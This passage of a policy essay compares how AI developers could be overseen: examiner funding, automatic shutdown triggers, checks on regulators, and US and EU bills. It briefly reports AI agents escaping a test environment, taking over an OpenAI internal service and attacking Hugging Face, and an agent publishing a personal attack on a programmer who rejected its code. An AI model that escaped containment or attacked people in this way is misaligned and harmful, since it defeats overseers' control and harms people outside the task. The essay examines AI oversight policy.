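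Senator Adam Schiff argued for permanent access in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The difficulty is making the monitors independent, which depends heavily on who employs them.

### Who pays the examiner

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it lacks the staff to check every component. At Boeing, these employees approved much of the 737 MAX, which had software that could push the plane's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know by how much. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

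The final report of the House transport committee (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who were authorised to act for the FAA perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and restricted its delegation of the review of critical new design features. Besides the conflict of interest, the FAA had lost track of what it needed to check, and paying the examiners differently would not have fixed that.

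Several US proposals would rely on verifiers, independent private firms that the government licenses to examine developers. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that circulated in June, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license them. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a developer that failed to report a hazard found by a verifier would face a $1 million penalty. Industry critics called the auditing regime aggressive and objected to the data it would make developers share.

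A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would prevent developers from tying payment to a favorable result. But a developer that can choose its evaluator can still hire a more lenient one the next year. For this reason, the auditor experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors at random as well as paying them a flat fee.

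Credit rating agencies show how little a licence can achieve by itself. They were registered with the US securities regulator, but their fees came from the banks whose securities they rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Examiners paid from taxes don't depend on a client for money, but their budgets can be cut. The NRC uses a third method, recovering most of its budget through compulsory fees from the companies it regulates. Such fees work well if the companies can't choose who receives them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, was also funded by fees, but banks could switch to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007, a year before it had to be rescued. Congress later abolished the office. Private verifiers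 competing for the business of a handful of AI developers would feel the same pressure to please them.

A company can also fund its overseer through a trust, as Meta does for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts. One of the board's founding members concedes in Just Security that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the trust's only contributor. The board now recruits its own members, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. A similar board for an AI developer could probably overrule a refusal to publish a report, but a company seems less likely to let it stop a launch worth $200 million.

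### What should happen without anyone deciding

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews with 27 AI professionals that enforcing consequences is "the critical bottleneck" once someone has diagnosed an accountability problem. Thirteen had technical jobs, seven were legal experts and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. The paper warns against relying on sanctions alone, since they can discourage people from engaging with accountability, and recommends rewards as well.

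The finding is plausible but rests on thin evidence. The interviews came from an earlier project with different questions, the researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and the paper does not report how many interviewees thought enforcement was the main obstacle. Few interviewees are likely to have seen a regulator try to obtain a frontier developer's logs. The interviews also showed that many people who build AI systems had never come across the standards that apply to them, and penalties can't deter people who don't know the rules.

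A law can get around a reluctant enforcer by fixing the consequence in advance. In the 1980s, US regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open for years, which made the eventual losses much larger. Since 1991, the law has required regulators to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls past set levels. If capital drops to 2% of assets, they must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days.

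An automatic rule works only if it measures the relevant risk. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. The rule measured capital, but the danger came from rising interest rates and depositors who could all withdraw their money at once. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks, but had been slow to force it to act.

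Nuclear licences tie the trigger more closely to the danger. If an emergency pump is out of order for longer than the licence allows, the operator must take a specified step, such as shutting down the reactor within a set number of hours. The requirement is automatic, so no official has to make the case for it first. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer whose agents escape a test environment to stop similar tests until an outside examiner confirms that the developer has closed the gap. After agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services in early July, such a rule would have required an outsider to approve restarting the hacking tests that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. The examiner might have missed the remaining gap, as OpenAI did, but someone with no stake in the test schedule would have checked for it.

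A developer also has to be able to stop its systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

A trigger that is too sensitive will halt harmless research, and staff will learn to describe escapes as something else, while nothing will set off a trigger that is too demanding. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met that threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, took a more useful approach to reporting. Three of its four triggers for a critical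 safety incident require no actual harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong.

A deadline hardly counts as a trigger if missing it has no consequence. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* examines a federal bill that would give the National Security Agency 21 days to test a new model. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency runs late, and the developer can release the model anyway.

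### Who checks the regulator

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

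The action against Anthropic is the clearest American example of a severe consequence imposed quickly. It required no trial, and the company could not absorb it as a business expense. But there was no published standard for judging whether the models were dangerous enough to withdraw. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) called the government's responses to the Anthropic and OpenAI models "haphazard". In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the senators asked what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

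Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a worse explanation, political retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that some commentators saw retaliation. That is not evidence of the motive for the June decision, but an agency that published its criteria and reasons could have answered the suspicion. Courts offer little help, because the export control statute exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review.

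Too many checks can keep a regulator from acting in time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that new US workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average to issue, and one had taken 19. An AI rule that took seven years would apply to systems that didn't exist when officials began drafting it. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator issue emergency orders immediately, but have each order expire within weeks unless the regulator publishes its reasons and a judge can review them.

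Courts are a poor check on a regulator that does too little. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Each rule matters a great deal to a few companies, while the public's interest in it is spread over millions of people who will never read it. The FAA's dependence on Boeing fits this account fairly well.

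*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a similar charge against Anthropic's draft. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. A company's support doesn't make a rule bad, and legislators need advice from people who understand the technology. But the high threshold for blocking a model would directly benefit companies that sell models, so it deserves more suspicion than the parts of the draft that would cost them money.

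According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's July text would have the GAO check for capture by reporting every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the developers. The GAO couldn't punish anyone, but Congress would learn of a problem before a disaster revealed it.

### Where AI differs from aircraft and reactors

Reactors run for decades, so an inspector can use knowledge of a reactor's design for a whole career, but AI developers replace their models within months. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that frontier models change without a published schedule and gain abilities that their makers barely understand. They therefore argue that supplier licensing, model certification and independent safety bodies should play a larger part than audits of the businesses that use the models.

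Licensing and certification both need a standard, though, and here the comparison with older industries is weakest. Nuclear inspectors can check a pump against an accepted engineering specification, but no equally well-tested specification exists for containing an AI agent that is good at hacking. Waiting for one would take too long, and a detailed rule written now might require the wrong precautions for years. A regulator could start with duties that don't depend on a containment specification, such as keeping tamper-evident logs and stopping after an escape.

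Aviation investigations often take more than a year, which is acceptable because the aircraft will fly for another twenty years. An AI investigation board would need to publish preliminary findings within weeks, and correct them later, for its advice to influence the next model.

Few people outside the companies can do this work, and they are in demand. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, show that by the time it came out in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined Cal OES, and a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and they are not evidence that anyone's advice was biased. But an official who may apply to a developer next year has a reason not to offend it. Higher public salaries would help, as would a waiting period before officials can join a company they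 examined, although a long wait would deter some good candidates.

Some AI systems have no obvious company to regulate. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent was built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. None of the five choices helps when an authority can't find anyone to question.

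### How today's systems compare

| | EU AI Office | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and punishment | The Commission does both | Cal OES receives reports; the attorney general investigates and sues; a court decides | The executive branch reviews models and can restrict them; the FTC separately investigates deception |
| Access | On demand, before or after an incident; no resident staff | Developers' own reports and summaries; subpoenas during an investigation | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release |
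| Who pays the officials | EU budget | State budget | Federal budget |
| What happens automatically | Incident reports fall due; the Commission need not open a case | Incident reports fall due; the attorney general need not sue | No published trigger |
| Who checks the regulator | EU courts, the European Parliament and EU auditors | State courts and the legislature | Congress; courts only weakly where export controls are involved |

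The EU has the strongest powers of access but too few specialists to use them on every developer. It could pay for more specialists by charging developers a fee, as it already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision under another law. The AI Act includes no such fee.

California has a determined attorney general but little routine information about compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction largely held in 2026, when the state sued after an attack that the victim had made public.

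The federal government has shown that it can stop a model within days, but it has not shown that it can explain its reasons. It is also starting to press for outside checks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### What the bills in Congress would change

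None of the proposals below is law. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of these proposals will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines developers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revised since by Rep. Lori Trahan | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
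| MONITOR Act | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Private verifiers | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards and can block a release; developers are liable for unintended acts of their models against others |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Introduced on 24 September; no committee vote scheduled by early October | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards; penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

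Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican sponsor, has not formally signed on to it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the nuclear model. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the July attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.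 Hiring and training resident evaluators takes time, but duties to keep logs and report escapes could start much sooner.

Schiff's September article favoured monitors inside the companies, whereas his bill relies on private verifiers. The bill also gives the government the most direct control, since a developer would need permission for each advanced release. A licence solves the problem of officials who are reluctant to enforce the rules, because it puts the burden on the company, which can't launch unless it proves it ran the biology test. But officials can also refuse or delay permission for political reasons, and after June that risk is no longer hypothetical.

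Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports penalties in the Schatz–Warner bill that would come to about $91 million for a single violation lasting a year. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million, but less than a tenth of the fine needed in the earlier example of the skipped test.

Whether federal law should replace state law remains in dispute. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also override state laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked senators to let states go further than federal law and to require independent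 audits.

Developers reasonably dislike answering to fifty states that each define an incident differently. A single set of reporting forms and deadlines would remove much of that burden without taking away anyone's power to sue. Keeping state enforcement also protects against regulatory capture, because a company that has won over one regulator still faces the others.

### Small developers and the case for existing law

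Safety rules tend to burden small companies more because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for a large developer but 10% of revenue for one that earns $10 million a year. If only the largest companies can afford to comply, regulation may protect them from competition. The main US laws and proposals all try to avoid this with size thresholds, but they measure size differently. The July FRONTIER Act based coverage on spending on AI research and development, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape.

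Research spending is a better threshold than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had no product on sale when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A company like that could train a very dangerous model and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. But no threshold based on money will cover a small team that makes an existing open model more dangerous at little cost.

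The most serious objection to all these designs is that governments may not need a new institution. California subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, using laws written long before modern AI. The FTC's investigations also rest on old laws. General laws don't become obsolete when the technology changes, and they don't create a specialised agency for the industry to capture. They also don't affect small developers unless those developers do something wrong.

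But officials can do little under existing law when there is no victim and no false statement. A developer that skipped a biology test it had never promised to run would probably have broken none of these older laws, and no official would have had a reason to ask about it.
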